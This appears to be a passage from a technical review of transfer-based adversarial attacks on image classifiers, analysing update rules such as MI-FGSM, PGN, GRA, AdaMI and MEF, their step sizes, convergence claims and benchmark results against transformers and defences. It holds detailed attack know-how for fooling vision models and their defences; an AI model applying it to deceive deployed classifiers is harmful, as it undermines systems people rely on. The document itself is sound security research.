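The ReLU condition makes the curvature part of the bound less informative. A ReLU network's class scores are linear in the pixels except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. Between kinks, the loss curves only because of the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, and this curvature vanishes as the surrogate's probability for the wrong class approaches 1. So the curvature part can be close to zero for a confidently misclassified example, even if the slope changes abruptly at nearby kinks. TPA and PGN both sample a neighbourhood,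 which picks up those changes.

Fan and colleagues tested TPA on 10,000 ImageNet images and report an average success rate of 90% against transformers, which they believe no transfer attack had reached before. TPA did worse in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. With the five original networks as surrogates, it averaged 28.2% over all 31 victims, compared with 25.4% for RAP, 30.1% for MEF, 34.5% for PGN and 30.1% for MI-FGSM. Of the four flatness attacks, only PGN clearly beat plain momentum. SIA, which transforms different regions of the image and has no flatness term, reached 45.1%, close to DRAP's 46.2%. The small budget and the different run lengths may have affected the ranking. Most of the attacks ran for 200 iterations, RAP for 400 and MI-FGSM for ten.

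### Gradient alignment and smoothness

Older theory suggests another way these attacks could work. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Lei Wu and colleagues found in experiments in 2018 that a locally rough loss surface harms transfer. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on transfer that depends on how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are.

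A standard inequality shows why both would matter. Suppose that the victim's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. A perturbation $u$ of length ℓ, at an angle θ to the victim's gradient, then guarantees a loss of at least

$$J'(x+u)\ \ge\ J'(x)+\ell\,\|\nabla J'(x)\|_2\cos\theta-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell^2.$$

In the earlier illustration for momentum, a single gradient had a similarity of 0.22 with the component that all gradients share, and the sum of ten had a similarity of 0.59. If the victim's gradient lies along that component, then for a gradient of length 1, with ℓ = 1 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed increase is 0.17 for the single gradient and 0.54 for the sum.

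The inequality does not involve the shape of the surrogate's loss around the finished example. An attack can transfer better because its direction agrees better with the victim's gradient, even if it ends where the surrogate's loss is steep. This is consistent with the gains from averaging, including those of attacks that have no flatness term. Alignment could also explain why flatness and transfer often appear together. Averaging over a neighbourhood cancels narrow features specific to the surrogate, which could both improve the direction and leave the example in a flatter region of the loss.

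The inequality is a weak guarantee for large perturbations because its last term grows with the square of their length. Its smoothness condition also applies to the victim model, which the attacker cannot change.

### Flat in the pixels or flat in the weights

The surrogate's loss depends on both its pixels and its weights, and researchers use "flat" for either. PGN and RAP keep the weights fixed and look for an image whose loss changes little when its pixels change. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a way of training networks, does the reverse. It keeps the training images fixed and looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change:

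$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le r}L(\theta+v).$$

Flatness in the weights and flatness in the input are connected. If a network's first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a matrix $W$, moving the image by $s$ adds $Ws$ to the result. Changing the weights by $Wsx^\top/\|x\|_2^2$ adds the same amount for that image. A network that tolerates all small changes to its first layer must therefore also tolerate some movement of the image. But the connection is limited because SAM flattens the loss around training images with their correct labels, whereas transfer depends on the loss at adversarial examples, where it is high.

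Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon studied flatness in the weights in *Going Further: Flatness at the Rescue of Early Stopping for Adversarial Example Transferability* (2023). Earlier work had found that stopping a surrogate's training early makes its adversarial examples transfer better. A common explanation was that networks learn robust, widely shared features first and brittle ones later. Gubri and colleagues found evidence against this explanation and linked the benefit to sharpness in the weights instead. Surrogates trained with SAM gave more transferable examples than early-stopped ones, particularly when SAM used large neighbourhoods.

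These experiments change the surrogate but not the update rule, so they cannot show that PGN works by finding flat maxima. If PGN's downhill gradients help by avoiding sharp features of the surrogate, they should help less on a surrogate trained to have fewer such features. Comparing δ = 0 with δ = 0.5 on an ordinary network and on its SAM-trained counterpart would test this prediction.

Flatness in the weights is also poorly defined, because it can change when the network's outputs do not. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. Every attack would produce the same examples on the rescaled network, and they would transfer equally well, but the network's sharpness in the weights would be different. The rescaling does not affect flatness in the pixels, because the outputs for every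 image stay the same and brightness has a fixed unit. Fan and colleagues cite work by Dinh and colleagues showing that networks with sharp loss surfaces can still perform well on test data, and later experiments in which sharpness and generalisation were only weakly correlated.

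## Step size, the sign function and adaptive updates

The methods described so far change which gradients an attack collects and where it computes them. Almost all of them then take the sign of the result and move every pixel by the same fixed amount. Other researchers have tried to change this part of the update, either to use more of the perturbation budget or to give attacks the convergence guarantees of ordinary optimisation methods.

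### What the sign function discards

Suppose two pixels have gradients of 100 and 0.01. Both gradients have sign +1, so with a step size of α = 1.6 both pixels become 1.6 units brighter. By the linear estimate, the change in the first pixel raises the loss by 160 and the change in the second raises it by 0.016.

Discarding the gradient's magnitude does no harm in a single step, since FGSM's equal moves are the best choice under the linear estimate. It matters more over several steps, because a gradient as small as 0.01 can change sign after a small change elsewhere in the image, and the pixel then moves the full 1.6 units back.

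The fixed step also keeps I-FGSM moving around near a peak. If the loss is highest when a pixel has changed by 5 units, the pixel goes to 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4, and then back and forth between the last two. Steps that shrink over time would solve the problem here, but not in general. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point to simple convex problems on which sign updates never converge. A loss of this kind, for two pixels $a$ and $b$, is

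$$J(a,b)=-|a-b|-0.1\,|a+b-20|,$$

which peaks at $a=b=10$. At $a=1$, $b=0$ the gradient is (−0.9, +1.1), so the sign step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by the same amount. Their sum stays at 1 however short the steps are, and the attack never approaches the peak. The gradient itself does contain the missing information, since 1.1 is larger than 0.9, and following it with shrinking steps would lead to the peak.

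### How much of the budget attacks use

With $T$ steps of ε/$T$, a pixel that takes $k$ steps against its final direction ends at a distance of

$$\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{2k}{T}\Big)$$

from its original value. It reaches the full ε only if all $T$ signs agree, and in a ten-step attack a single contrary step already costs it a fifth of the budget.

Zhu and colleagues measured a mean change of 10 to 11 units for MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM and Admix, which blends part of another photograph into the input. To find out why these attacks leave so much of the budget unused, they followed MI-FGSM and Admix step by step. More than 95% of pixels kept moving until the end, so the budget goes unused because pixels reverse direction, not because they stop early. They also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of the attack.

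That last figure cannot hold for the whole attack. A pixel that reverses $f$ times in ten steps finishes at most 16 − 1.6$f$ units from its original value, so a mean change of at least 10 units allows at most 3.75 reversals per pixel on average, or about 42% of the nine opportunities. The share of the budget used also varies between set-ups. Zhao and colleagues' image-quality score for MI-FGSM, computed on a different surrogate, implies a mean change of at least 13 units.

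### GRA's decay indicator

Zhu and colleagues take frequent reversals as a sign that a pixel is close to its best value and keeps stepping over it. Besides weighting gradients by relevance, their attack GRA therefore shortens a pixel's step each time its direction changes. Every pixel $i$ has a multiplier $M_i$, which the attack updates by comparing the signs of the old and new momentum totals:

$$M_{t+1,i}=\begin{cases}M_{t,i} & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1,i})=\operatorname{sign}(g_{t,i})\\ \eta\,M_{t,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

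$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,M_{t+1}\odot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The standard setting is η = 0.94. The multipliers start at 1/η so that the first step has the normal length: the first total always differs in sign from the initial total of zero, so the multipliers are immediately scaled by η.

At this setting the indicator has a mild effect and cannot bring a pixel to a stop within ten steps. Even a pixel that reverses at every step moves 57% of the normal distance at the tenth step, and it would need 38 reversals before its step fell below 10% of the original length.

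The ablation is consistent with the indicator having a small effect. Zhu and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 1, the value that switches the indicator off, and found the best results near 0.94. Judging by the scales of their plot, results vary across this range by no more than about five percentage points for normally trained victims and two for adversarially trained ones. GRA's lead over variance tuning from the same surrogate was 17 and 25 points, so most of that lead comes from something other than the indicator.

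The reasoning behind the indicator is also open to doubt. A pixel may reverse often because it is near a peak or because its gradients are mostly noise, and the gradients at successive steps of an attack have almost nothing in common. For a noisy pixel, a shorter step limits the influence of later gradients without bringing the pixel closer to any optimum.

### Adaptive step sizes

Tao and colleagues start from the identity

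$$\operatorname{sign}(d_i)=\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i^2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the loss gradient at pixel $i$. I-FGSM is therefore ordinary gradient ascent in which each pixel has its own step size, α/|$d_i$|, set by the current gradient alone. An obvious extension is to set it from past gradients as well. AdaGrad, a method for training networks, divides by the root mean square of all the gradients so far:

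$$x_{t+1,i}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Bigg\{x_{t,i}^{adv}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\cdot\frac{d_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}d_{j,i}^2+c}}\Bigg\}$$

The tiny constant $c$ prevents division by zero.

In the two-pixel example, both pixels still move equally if their gradients stay at 100 and 0.01, because the rule divides each gradient by its own history. But it does restore information about how each gradient changes over time. A pixel whose gradient has been around 100 and suddenly falls to 0.01 now hardly moves, whereas I-FGSM would move it by the full α. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, replacing the sign function with this rule raised I-FGSM's success rate from 20.6% to 21.4% on Inception-v3 and from 24.9% to 28.4% on DenseNet-121.

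**AI-FGTM.** The Adam iterative fast gradient tanh method comes from *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020). Adam is a widely used training method that keeps running records of both the gradients and their squares. As Wang, Ge and colleagues write the attack, it computes

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\mu_1 d_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\mu_2 d_t^2,$$

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha_t\tanh\Big(\frac{\lambda\,m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+c}\Big)\Big\}.$$

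The step sizes divide up the budget in fixed proportions:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\varepsilon\,b_t}{\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}b_i},\qquad b_t=\frac{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}}$$

(The review prints the numerator as $b_{t+1}$, in which case the steps would not add up exactly to ε.)

The tanh function is a smooth version of the sign function. It is close to ±1 for large inputs and close to zero for small ones, so a pixel with conflicting gradients moves by a small step. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the smaller perturbation as the main advantage of tanh. The parameter λ sets how quickly the function saturates. When the ratio of $m$ to $\sqrt v$ is 1, a pixel moves by 57% of the full step at λ = 0.65 and by 86% at λ = 1.3. In tests that combined the attack with resized and shifted inputs, λ = 0.65 was about as successful as the momentum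 version, with a much less visible perturbation. λ = 1.3 was much more successful than the momentum version, and its perturbation was still less visible.

With Adam's usual constants, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the ten steps would grow from 0.9 units to 1.9. Researchers who want to emphasise gradients near the clean image instead make the early steps longest.

**AdaMSI-FGM.** Long, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*, adapt both the momentum and the step size. Attacks of this family have the general form

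$$g_{t+1}=\mu_t g_t+d_t,\qquad x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+A_t\,g_{t+1}\},$$

where the diagonal matrix $A_t$ contains one step size per pixel and replaces the sign. In AdaMSI-FGM the momentum parameter $\mu_t$ also changes during the attack, and the convergence proof does not require it to rise or fall steadily. The proof covers general convex functions, with no need for smoothness. For an attacker, who maximises the loss, this means that the loss has to be concave, or dome-shaped.

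The result is a bound on regret, the total amount by which the losses at each step fall short of the best achievable loss. The bound grows as $\sqrt T$, so the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. Adam-type methods had a slightly weaker bound of $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Over ten steps, the logarithm makes little difference, and the constants in the two bounds matter more.

### The momentum-based adaptive matrix

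Tao and colleagues' own attack, AdaMI, keeps MI-FGSM's running total and divides it by an average of its own past sizes:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu_t g_t+\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_1},\qquad v_{t+1,i}=\beta v_{t,i}+(1-\beta)\,g_{t+1,i}^2$$

$$x_{t+1,i}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_{t,i}^{adv}+\alpha_t\frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}+c}}\Big\}$$

With β = 0 and a constant step size, AdaMI is the same as MI-FGSM. With a larger β, it takes a shorter step for a pixel whose total has shrunk. If a pixel's total is 3 after the first step and 2 after the second, MI-FGSM moves it by the same distance both times, while AdaMI with β = 0.5 multiplies $\alpha_t$ by 1.41 at the first step and by 0.97 at the second. The difference is greatest when a total passes through zero, because AdaMI then barely moves the pixel while MI-FGSM moves it by the full α.

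The experiments used 1,000 images and a budget of ε = 8, half the usual one. From ResNet-34 to Inception-v3, success rose from 36.8% for MI-FGSM to 38.4% for AdaMI. The matrix also fits other momentum attacks, including PGN and neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS). These are the averages over seven victims, three convolutional networks and four transformers or related designs:

| Base attack | With the sign | With the adaptive matrix |
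|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| PGN | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| NCS | 52.3% | 54.3% |

The gains of less than one point are hard to distinguish from the effect of tuning. Tao and colleagues chose β by a search that took transfer into account, and β = 0 nearly restores the original attack. If they searched on the same victims, the adaptive version could hardly do worse than the original. The paper also reports two sets of results for EMI-FGSM, and the adaptive version never does worse in one but does slightly worse on two transformers in the other, with 21.9% against 22.1% on ViT-S and 15.9% against 16.7% on ConViT-B.

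The gain over MI-FGSM is better supported but depends on the surrogate. It averages 3.8 points when the surrogate is Inception-v3, but only 0.4 when it is the transformer Swin-T, with four of the seven victim models becoming slightly harder to fool. In a separate test on Chinese traffic signs, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-34 to VGG-16 rose from 23.9% to 32.3%.

Part of the improvement may come from a larger change to the image. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of altered images departs from the originals, was 30.3 for MI-FGSM and 34.6 for AdaMI. A larger change cannot explain all of the improvement, because a variant that divides by past gradients instead of past totals had an even higher distance, 37.3, but on average transferred no better than MI-FGSM.

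AdaMI also has a convergence theorem, which assumes a concave loss with bounded gradients, step sizes that shrink as $\alpha/\sqrt t$, and momentum that shrinks as $\mu\lambda^{t-1}$ with λ below 1. The theorem limits how far the loss at $\bar x_T$, the average of all the images the attack has visited, falls below the maximum. It does not cover the last image, which is the one the attacker submits. The guarantee is also too loose to be informative for an attack of normal length, because the proof includes a term proportional to $1/\big((1-\lambda)^2T\big)$, which is 100,000 at ten steps with the λ = 0.999 used in the experiments.

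The assumption that the loss is concave is a more basic problem. Tao and colleagues argue that it is approximately concave because the permitted region is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but a convex loss can rise too. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex within each region where the class scores are linear in the input. Over a box of permitted changes, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, where every pixel has moved by the full ε. Where the loss has that shape, full-length steps are an advantage because there is no interior peak.

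One practical benefit of the shrinking step size is that the attacker does not have to choose the number of steps in advance, which the rule α = ε/$T$ requires. AdaMI adds no gradient evaluations, and it took 23.8 seconds in the tests, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM.

### Staircase weights and patch-wise steps

Adaptive methods compare a pixel with its own past. The staircase sign method compares it with the other pixels in the image:

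$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\,W_t\odot\operatorname{sign}(d_t)\}$$

It sorts the gradients into intervals by size and gives each interval its own weight in $W_t$, so the pixel with a gradient of 100 would move farther than the one with 0.01. SMI-FGRM also gives larger gradients larger steps, but it uses a smooth formula instead of intervals. It takes the logarithm of each gradient's size, standardises the results across the image and passes them through a sigmoid. If the image had only those two pixels, their gradients would differ by a factor of 10,000 and their steps by a factor of 2.7.

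The patch-wise attack of Gao and colleagues keeps the sign but multiplies the step by an amplification factor. With a factor of 5, each step is 8 units long, and two steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit. The pixel from the beginning of the report, whose gradient was negative at two steps out of ten, would then finish at 16 instead of 9.6. To spread the excess over the surrounding pixels, the attack adds

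$$\gamma\cdot\operatorname{sign}(W*C),$$

where $C$ is the excess, $W*$ is a blurring operation and γ sets the size of the extra move. Neighbouring pixels therefore tend to move together, in patches.

### Tuning the ordinary settings

In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang, Yao and Wang tested how much attackers could gain by changing only the number of steps, their length and the decay factor. They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and between 1 and 20 steps. Most momentum attacks, unlike I-FGSM, improved at first with more steps, and VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20. Making every step up to 20% longer helped several momentum attacks, but steps that were too long weakened the attacks, especially the patch-wise attack, whose steps are already amplified.

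For their test against Google's image-recognition service, they chose these settings:

| Attack | Steps | Decay factor μ | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2 | none | none |
| MI-FGSM | 5 | 1.2 | none |
| Patch-wise | 18 | 0.95 | steps 20% shorter |
| VMI-FGSM | 32 | 1.0 | 15 samples instead of 20 |
| GI-FGSM | 4 | 1.3 | 9 preliminary steps instead of 5 |

Average success rose from 23.6% to about 35%, but the test used only 100 images. The new settings increase VMI-FGSM's gradient evaluations from 210 to 512, while the changes to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM reduce the computation those attacks need.

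The paper also tests schedules that take long steps first and short ones later. At step $i$, counting from 1, the step size is proportional to $\ln(T-i)$, $T-i$, $e^{T-i}$ or $1/i^p$. The logarithm is undefined at $i=T$, so an implementer has to shift the index. The paper says that scheduling consistently improves all seven attacks, but this holds only for the best schedule for each attack. At ten steps, the success rate fell in seven of the 28 combinations of attack and schedule. The exponential schedule raised MI-FGSM from 55.6% to 59.9% but lowered the patch-wise attack from 60.2% to 52.1%.

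Much of the benefit disappears when the constant-step attacks are also tuned. The logarithmic schedule raised VMI-FGSM from 69.5% to 73.9% at the default settings, but a well-tuned constant step reached 73.8%. With both versions tuned, the best schedule gains an average of 1.3 points across the seven attacks.

The first step of the exponential schedule uses 63% of the budget, more than all the later steps together, so later gradients cannot reverse a pixel's overall direction. Every pixel therefore ends up on the same side of its original value as under FGSM, and only the distances differ. With I-FGSM, this schedule succeeded on 37.8% of images at ten steps and on 46.2% with its best settings. Since the directions are identical in both cases, the eight-point difference must come from how far the pixels move.

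Long early steps leave the later gradients with little influence. Zhang, Yao and Wang instead use a "dual example", a second copy of the image that starts from random noise and follows I-FGSM with steps that begin short and grow longer. The attack computes its gradients on this copy, which stays near the clean image for longer, and uses them to update the real adversarial example. With constant steps for the real example, this raised I-FGSM's success rate from 36.1% to 48.9% at ten steps. Averaging the gradients of several dual examples raised it to 62.3% but took several times as much computation.

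### Whether faster convergence should improve transfer

Like Nesterov's theorem, the guarantees for AdaMSI-FGM and AdaMI concern only the surrogate's loss, so only experiments can show whether faster convergence improves transfer.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude in their review that attacks that converge faster tend to transfer better, citing NI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and AI-FGTM as support. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* likewise credits Adam with reaching larger losses in ten iterations. AdaMI's loss on the surrogate also rose faster than MI-FGSM's, and its examples usually transferred slightly better.

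But the review's own results fit poorly with this. AI-FGTM averaged 36.3%, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%. AdaMSI-FGM reached only 39.9%, while VMI-FGSM, which has no comparable convergence guarantee, reached 52.7%.

Tao and colleagues' results also show that greater success on the surrogate does not always bring better transfer. With the transformer Visformer-S as the surrogate, AdaMI raised success on the surrogate by six points, from 87.4% to 93.4%, but average transfer by only 1.2 points. With Inception-v3, it raised success on the surrogate by one point and transfer by 3.8. When the attacks used three surrogates at once, AdaMI fooled each of them more often than NCS did, but against ResNet-101 NCS succeeded on 59.9% of images and AdaMI on 32.5%. Tao and colleagues concede that AdaMI is best suited to attacking the surrogate itself, and that transfer depends on more than optimisation.

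The dual example is stronger evidence against the convergence argument. The attack never computes a gradient at the image it is building, so it cannot correct that image's position as an optimiser would, yet it still transfers much better than I-FGSM.

None of these comparisons holds the surrogate's loss fixed. One could do so by stopping AdaMI once it reaches the loss that MI-FGSM reaches in ten steps, then comparing how well the two sets of examples transfer. AdaMI's advantage would disappear if it came only from faster optimisation, and would remain if the scaling gave a better direction.

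## Which method helps, and when

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a new attack, and each paper chose its own surrogates, victims and baselines. For their 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues tested 27 gradient-based attacks in the same way. They generated all the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 photographs, with ε = 16 and usually ten updates. They measured success on 13 models: ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

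### The 2026 benchmark

The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools on almost every image. Success on the surrogate doesn't measure transfer, so the last column of this table averages only the other 12 models. The numbers of gradient evaluations follow from each attack's published settings.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
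|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 10 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 10 | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| RAP | 2,800 to 3,400 | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| GRA | 210 | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | about 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |

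Excluding the surrogate from the averages doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but it does change some of the gaps between them. I-FGSM trails FGSM by less than three points in the published averages, which include the surrogate, and by seven points on the other 12 models.

With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% on one victim model has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaging over the victim models removes only part of that error because they all classify the same images. The gap between MEF and PGN is far too large to be chance, but the order of VMI-FGSM, RAP and EMI-FGSM could easily change with another set of images.

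Adapting the step size changed little in AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM. The natural baseline for both is MI-FGSM, which computes the same number of gradients. AI-FGTM scores two points lower than MI-FGSM, and AdaMSI-FGM just under two points higher. The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues makes a stronger criticism, taking the fact that both methods score below VMI-FGSM as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier work. But VMI-FGSM computes 21 times as many gradients as either method.

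The benchmark ranks some attacks that its own authors devised. Xiaosen Wang is first author on the VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM papers, and he and Zhijin Ge are both co-authors on the PGN paper. MEF, which ranks first, has a different lead author.

Another group's results match the top of the table more closely than the middle. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, also computed examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3. PGN succeeded on 86.8% of images in their test and 85.5% in the benchmark. Their own attack, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), succeeded on 90.2%, close to the 91.4% that Wang, Ge and colleagues measured for the closely related MEF. The two groups' results for VMI-FGSM differ by 16 points (73.5% and 57.3%). Niu and colleagues measured 58.1%, which supports the lower figure.

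### Scores beside cost

RAP needs about 2,800 gradient evaluations with Qin and colleagues' settings, and 3,400 with the ten inner steps that Qiu, Duan and colleagues used. These settings start the inner search at iteration 100, so if the benchmark had used them with its usual ten iterations, the search would never have begun and RAP would have been the same as I-FGSM. But RAP fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images, compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM, so the benchmark must have used different settings or more iterations. Wang, Ge and colleagues give such settings only in their code, so RAP may have needed a different number of gradient evaluations in their test than the table lists.

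For MEF, the best guide is NCS. It draws 20 samples in each of ten steps and computes one gradient at each, which makes 200 evaluations and fits the claim that MEF needs half as much computation as PGN. NCS avoids a second gradient per sample by reusing gradients from the two previous steps. With $x_{t,i}$ as the random sample and $\tilde g_{t,i}$ as the gradient of sample $i$ at step $t$, it computes the new gradient at

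$$x'_{t,i}=x_{t,i}-\gamma\operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_{t-2,i}-\tilde g_{t-1,i}),$$

where γ is 0.15ε, or 2.4 brightness units. Qiu, Duan and colleagues describe this shift as a search for neighbours with a low loss. As printed, however, the formula adds the latest gradient and subtracts the one before it, so the sample moves uphill along the latest gradient. They also tried a simpler rule that moves downhill along the latest gradient, and it transferred less well. If the printed signs are correct, the better rule has more in common with gradient-guided sampling than with a search for bad neighbours.

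At about 200 evaluations, VMI-FGSM averages 48.8% on the 12 victims, GRA 65.4% and MEF 75.7%. An attacker who uses MEF instead of VMI-FGSM therefore gains about 27 points with roughly the same computation. PGN needs twice as much computation as MEF and scores 7.5 points lower.

Attacks that use few gradient evaluations also differ a good deal. The diverse-inputs method originally used one altered copy per step, which adds no gradient evaluations to MI-FGSM. In the benchmark, it raises the average on the 12 victims from 33.1% to 45.6%. With ten evaluations, this combination comes within about five points of RAP, EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, which need between 11 and several hundred times as many. When only ten evaluations are possible, changing the input is probably a better first choice than a new form of momentum.

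A fair baseline for the sampling attacks would average the same number of gradients in the simplest way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared variance tuning with such a baseline in an earlier benchmark, TA-Bench, described in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. The baseline added uniform noise to the image and averaged the gradients, using as many backward passes per step as variance tuning. Averaged over their surrogates, it fooled victim models more often than variance tuning did. They conclude that the noise and averaging may matter more than the mechanism proposed for variance tuning. This fits the earlier argument that a correction from the previous image mainly adds noise.

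The 2026 benchmark has no plain gradient-averaging baseline, so we can't tell from it how much of the lead of GRA, PGN or MEF comes from averaging alone. Niu and colleagues tested a plain mean of 20 gradients, which scored seven points lower than GRA and 16 lower than gradient-guided sampling. Choosing carefully where to sample gradients therefore seems to help, but much less than a comparison with MI-FGSM suggests.

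### Convolutional networks and transformers

These are the benchmark's averages for each type of victim, again without the surrogate:

| Attack | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
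| RAP | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| GRA | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| PGN | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |

The choice of update rule matters most when the attacked model is a transformer. MI-FGSM fools ViT on 14.5% of images, PGN on 50.1% and MEF on 68.4%. On convolutional networks, MI-FGSM succeeds about half the time and MEF has little room to improve.

An attack's rank also depends on the victim model. RAP beats VMI-FGSM by 14 points on convolutional networks but does worse than VMI-FGSM on transformers and defences. Most early papers tested only convolutional networks, where RAP would have ranked well ahead.

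ViT is much harder to fool than Swin or Visformer, which MEF fools about 88% of the time. Both of these transformers borrow features from convolutional networks, which presumably makes them more like the ResNet-50 surrogate.

### Defences, and what counts as success

A defended model often misclassifies photographs that nobody has attacked, and the usual success rate counts those errors as successes. Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy on the clean images, so their results allow a correction. In this table ResNet-50 is the surrogate and "look-ahead" means the version that uses the previous gradient:

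| Victim | Clean error | PGD | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model (AT) | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Another adversarially trained model (AT2) | 23.0% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| NRP, a purifying network | 9.8% | 78.9% | 49.4% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.4% |
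| ViT, undefended | 5.3% | 21.2% | 31.4% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

On AT, MI-FGSM's 22.6% is only 0.4 points above the error on clean images, a difference of about 20 photographs out of 5,000. PGD's success rate is slightly below the clean error. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of images, the clean error is $c$, and the attack never repairs a clean error, then the share of correctly classified images that it turns into errors is

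$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

By this measure, MI-FGSM transfer attacks succeed 0.5% of the time on AT and 54% of the time on AT2, even though both models were adversarially trained and have almost the same clean error.

Most attack papers use "adversarially trained" for networks that went through ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, separately trained models to the training data. Dong and colleagues kept only images that these networks classified correctly, so errors on clean images do not inflate their results. Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Qiu, Duan and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 58.9% for PGN and 64.5% for NCS against three such networks.

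The benchmark's adversarially trained model is much harder to attack. I-FGSM scores 39.7% on it, MI-FGSM 40.6%, MEF 47.6% and GRA, the best of the 27 attacks, 49.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't report clean error, but I-FGSM hardly transfers to anything else in their tests, so most of its 39.7% is probably clean error. If so, ten years of better update rules would have added about ten points. The wide sampling neighbourhoods of GRA and PGN seem to help a little, since both attacks do slightly better than MEF on this model and on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies noisy copies of the image and uses the most common label.

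Changing the surrogate helps far more. When Zhao and colleagues computed examples on an adversarially trained surrogate, success on the adversarially trained target (AT) rose to 62.0%, while no attack using another surrogate exceeded 26%. But success on DenseNet-121, an ordinary network, was only 77.7%, compared with 85.7% for MI-FGSM using the standard surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate to change its gradients, reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained model and 85.7% on randomised smoothing.

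Purifying defences, which try to remove the perturbation before classification, give less consistent results. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on NRP, adding momentum lowers attack success from 78.9% to 49.4%, and looking ahead raises it to as much as 93.3%. In the benchmark, momentum raises success on NRP from 42.3% to 58.5%, and looking ahead makes almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues argue that a defence can overfit to attacks like those used to build it. That might explain why NRP blocks one attack and not another, but it doesn't explain why two laboratories found opposite effects of momentum.

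Methods that need few gradient evaluations can do well against DiffPure. The patch-wise attack, which makes neighbouring pixels change together, succeeds on 38.3% of images with ten gradient evaluations, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM and 22.9% for VMI-FGSM. The translation-invariant method, which blurs the gradient before each step, raises MI-FGSM's success rate to 32.3% without extra gradient evaluations. But it lowers success on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%, so it is useful for attacking purifiers rather than as a general improvement. Smooth perturbations may survive DiffPure better because it adds and then removes fine noise.

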